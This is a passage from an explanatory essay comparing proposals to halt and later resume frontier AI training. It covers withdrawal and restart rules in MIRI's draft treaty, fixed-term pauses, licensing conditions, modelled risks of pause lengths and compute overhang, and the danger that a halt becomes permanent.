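The FLOP limits are easier to change. The technical body can revise them unless a council member vetoes the change. Article XIII also lets it test any model trained within the limits, which shows how capable models of that size have become. The obvious reason to revise a limit is to lower it as methods improve, but the body could raise one by the same procedure. Raising a limit far enough to restart frontier training would presumably count as changing the agreement's purposes, which requires an amendment.

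A government can also leave the agreement if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests, a phrase from the Chemical Weapons Convention, and gives 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the convention. It must spend the year helping the other members certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It must also hand over its registered clusters and advanced chipmaking machines to a custodian that the council approves, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues found no ready precedent for these last two requirements. After the government leaves, the remaining members may still sanction it or attack its facilities if it pursues superintelligence.

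These terms could work against a small state, but probably not against the United States or China. A government that left the agreement in order to race would have no reason to surrender the chips it needed. If it kept 100,000 H100s and shut out the inspectors, it could finish the example run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in five months, well before the notice expired. Scher and colleagues cite North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its nuclear programme despite sanctions.

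They list stronger measures that the draft leaves out. Each country could install switches that permanently disable the other's clusters, the licences that keep chips running could require approval from several governments, or the most important data centres could be located in third countries able to seize them. Governments would have to accept one of these when they signed, because nobody would agree to it in the middle of a crisis.

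### Twenty years, ten years and 2040

The 20 years in *A Narrow Path* are a minimum, so permission to resume would not come automatically in year 21. Phase 2 begins once the national laws are holding and the international system is stable. Scientists and companies could then work towards AI that transforms society, as long as people remained in control of it.

Much of Phase 2 would be spent developing the means of judging safety: a science of intelligence, ways of measuring it, and engineering methods that make a system safe by design. Miotti said in the Future of Life Institute interview that nobody can yet measure machine intelligence, which affects how the ban would end as well as the ban itself. If the scientists had not succeeded by year 20, regulators would reach that date unable to tell whether a proposed system was safe.

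The hardwired pause would be shorter. Holliday described it to Nautilus as "temporary but durable", lasting perhaps ten years. Its length depends on gains in training efficiency, so it reflects how long governments could enforce the pause, whereas MIRI's halt would last as long as the safety problems take to solve. Nobody has given a reason to expect the two periods to match. The pause would also end if verification failed, however dangerous frontier training still was.

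The hardwired pause does have the advantage that other governments would see a restart coming long before the first training run, provided that inspectors were still watching. Factories would first have to go back to making chips that can train AI models.

The AI Futures Project's Plan A also sets dates, with a pause in 2035 and a restart in 2040. According to Semafor, the pause would let the industry build safeguards, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the group, said that enjoying the growth depended on avoiding the risks. The 2040 date is presumably an estimate of when the safeguards would be ready.

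### Conditions without a date

Aguirre's caps allow training below 10^27 FLOP, so resumption under his plan means approving something larger or more dangerous. In *Keep the Future Human*, he proposes tiered licences. At the top tier, a developer would have to give quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before building the system. Regulators would rely on the developer's safety case and independent audits. He wants the guarantees first because he thinks companies would be under enormous pressure to use a system once they had paid for it.

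He leaves the final choice about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, for later. People might create a controllable form of it, or even let machines run the world if convinced that the machines would do it better and treat people well. He asks that they decide with a deep scientific understanding of AI and after an inclusive global discussion, but he does not say what would mark the end of that discussion.

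In October 2025, tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done "safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Scher and colleagues offer their draft agreement as an example of what such a ban could look like in practice. But the statement covers only superintelligence, so frontier training could continue in the meantime, and the draft does not require public buy-in. Under Article XIV, the two governments could restart training without asking their publics.

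Opinion surveys could give both tests numerical thresholds. A treaty might require that nine in ten researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below one in a hundred. That condition would clearly not have been met in 2023, when 38 per cent of surveyed researchers put the chance at one in ten or higher. The thresholds would be arbitrary, but anyone could repeat the survey. Public support is harder to measure because Chinese respondents might not feel free to contradict their government. Negotiators would also have to decide whether to require a majority in each country or a majority of the world's population.

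A proposal published in 2026 would avoid a complete halt by having an international body hold most of the world's frontier computing in a few secure facilities and coordinate AI development there. Its members would agree on capability limits that apply both inside and outside the facilities, and adjust them over time. At first, the body would have a streamlined decision-making process like that of the European Coal and Steel Community, which put the coal and steel industries of six countries under a common authority in the 1950s. Member states could still stop a dangerous project through means including shared off-switches and, in extreme cases, intervention by a single state.

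This resembles the monitored project in MIRI's fourth condition, but would start at once, before the field of alignment had any track record. Compliance would be easy to check because the body would run the chips itself. Members would still have to agree on when to raise a limit, and being able to stop each other would not help them do that.

| Plan | What opens the way | Who judges | Could others check it? |
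|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | Technical results, then a vote | United States and China, by consensus | The record of solved problems, largely; whether it carries over to stronger systems, no |
| *A Narrow Path* | At least 20 years and a stable international system | Presumably national regulators and the international commission | The years, yes; safety, only if Phase 2 produces the measurements |
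| Hardwired pause | A term of about ten years | The governments that signed | Yes, and the change in the factories would be visible |
| Aguirre | Guarantees for each system; public discussion for AGI | Regulators and auditors; nobody specified for AGI | Partly |
| Superintelligence statement | Scientific consensus and public support | Nobody specified | Yes, if a treaty fixed the survey and the figures |
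| International compute body | A decision to raise a limit | The body's members | Yes, inside its own facilities |

### Vague conditions and the veto

Two hostile governments would interpret a date the same way, but they would find it harder to agree on whether controls are "strong" or caution is "due". A government that wanted to restart training could say these conditions had been met, its rival could say they had not, and neither could prove its case.

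The vagueness about when training could resume is partly deliberate and partly sensible. Nobody knows yet what convincing evidence of safety will look like, and a precise test written now might measure the wrong thing or give companies a target to train towards. Governments could write the tests during the halt. Before each of the conferences held every three years, the technical body could publish the problems that experts still considered serious and the evidence that would settle each one. Supporters and opponents of a restart would then have accepted which questions needed answering before anyone proposed it.

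The four conditions are advisory, and better wording would not make them bind the council, because Article XIV requires only the council's consensus to restart training. The United States and China could agree to restart with none of the conditions met, whatever the other members thought. Either country could also refuse for a reason unrelated to safety, such as wanting more time to catch up in chipmaking.

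Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule makes the agreement harder to weaken under short-term pressure. That is true while the two governments are under different pressures, but if both came to believe that a third country was close to superintelligence, they might well agree to restart within days. A larger council would make both reckless and justified restarts harder.

### When the date arrives before the science

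A fixed term reassures companies and voters that the halt is temporary. But governments have to choose the term before they know how much time they need. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates the chance of a global catastrophe after mutual pauses of different lengths. The answer depends heavily on the takeoff period, the stretch of very rapid AI progress, and on how long it would last at full speed:

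| Pause that both sides respect | Takeoff of 18 months | Takeoff of 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 6.7% | 26.1% |
| 36 months | 2.3% | 10.3% |

These percentages depend on assumptions about risk that nobody can confirm, so comparing them is more informative than any single figure. A three-year pause leaves more than four times as much risk if takeoff is twice as long. Negotiators who fixed the date for resuming training in advance would be relying on one column being correct.

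A country that pauses alone has less choice about when to resume. In the same model, a leader can pause for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it, and the chance of catastrophe is still 29 per cent with the shorter takeoff and 49 per cent with the longer one. Holliday suggests that a unilateral American pause might interest China in joining. If it did not, the United States would have to restart training or give up its lead.

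A known end date also weakens cooperation in the final years. Eichengreen and his co-authors argue in Mint that governments would keep to a pause because they are in a repeated game, in which the immediate gain from cheating may be smaller than the later losses if the agreement collapses. That argument is good in year two of a ten-year pause but weaker in year nine, when there is little cooperation left to lose and each government wants its data centres, staff and code ready for the day the pause ends. The game in *Agreements Have a Clock* stops when the remaining pause is as long as the follower needs to catch up, so its results do not cover the period after that. Governments could reduce the problem by deciding on an extension well before the end, perhaps in year six or seven.

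A halt could also lead to a sudden jump in capabilities when training resumes. If the stock of chips usable for training doubled each year of a five-year halt, and training methods became 1.5 times as efficient each year, the first run could use the equivalent of 243 times as much computing as before, with chips accounting for a factor of 32 and methods for about 7.6. Developers could advance several model generations in one run, with no time to study those in between. The AI Futures Project has warned that unused computing could cause a very fast takeoff after an agreement ends, according to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists the same build-up among the ways a pause can backfire.

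*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also contains a model in which an early pause reduces total risk even though chips accumulate. A laboratory that pauses for 12 months at the start adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk because it holds its existing system for longer, and then avoids 0.201 because extra computing gets it through the dangerous period faster. The benefit shrinks the later the pause starts, and disappears if it starts at about month 13. But the model assumes that the danger of each advance rises only in proportion to its speed. If rapid progress is disproportionately dangerous, which is a large part of the reason for wanting a halt, the faster catch-up could cancel the benefit.

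Restarting in steps would deal with most of this. The technical body in MIRI's draft could raise the limit from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP, test the resulting models for a year or two, and propose another increase only if it found nothing alarming. The draft also allows a cap on chip production, which would keep the build-up small. The hardwired pause would leave few chips able to train when it ended, but factories might need limits on how quickly they replaced those chips.

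### A halt that nobody can end

Critics also fear that a temporary halt could in effect become permanent. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that people would foresee a sudden jump in capabilities at the restart and hesitate to allow it. On this view, waiting would make the jump larger, so they would extend the pause again or lift it only very slowly.

The mechanism is plausible, but it depends on chips and methods continuing to improve during the halt. If production caps and research limits kept the jump small, there would be less reason to hesitate. Supporters of a long halt could also reply that people who extend it after looking at the evidence are using the procedure properly. But MIRI's May 2025 agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, lists as unanswered questions what the world would look like after a halt, how it could reach a state with no significant yearly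 risk of extinction, and how it could avoid a permanent or authoritarian order.

Unlimited duration combined with a veto makes the problem worse, since one government can prolong the halt by doing nothing. If the treaty instead lapsed unless its members renewed it, one impatient government could end the halt by refusing to renew. The first arrangement is safer if restarting early could cause an irreversible disaster, but it forgoes the benefits of better AI during the extra years, including medicines that might have saved lives. For anyone who takes the 10 per cent risk of extinction seriously, that loss is worth accepting for some years, though not for ever.

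Agreements with no end date can still collapse. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty also had unlimited duration, and it lasted 32 years before the United States withdrew in 2019, accusing Russia of cheating. Scher and colleagues expect that leaders may one day have to weigh the risk that a secret project will build superintelligence against the risk of cancelling the agreement and building it themselves. Under Article XI, the council can respond to a violation by demanding more monitoring or the surrender of chips. But if the United States or China were accused, it could block these demands, just as it could block an inspection. The other government would then have to either live with its suspicion or leave the agreement.
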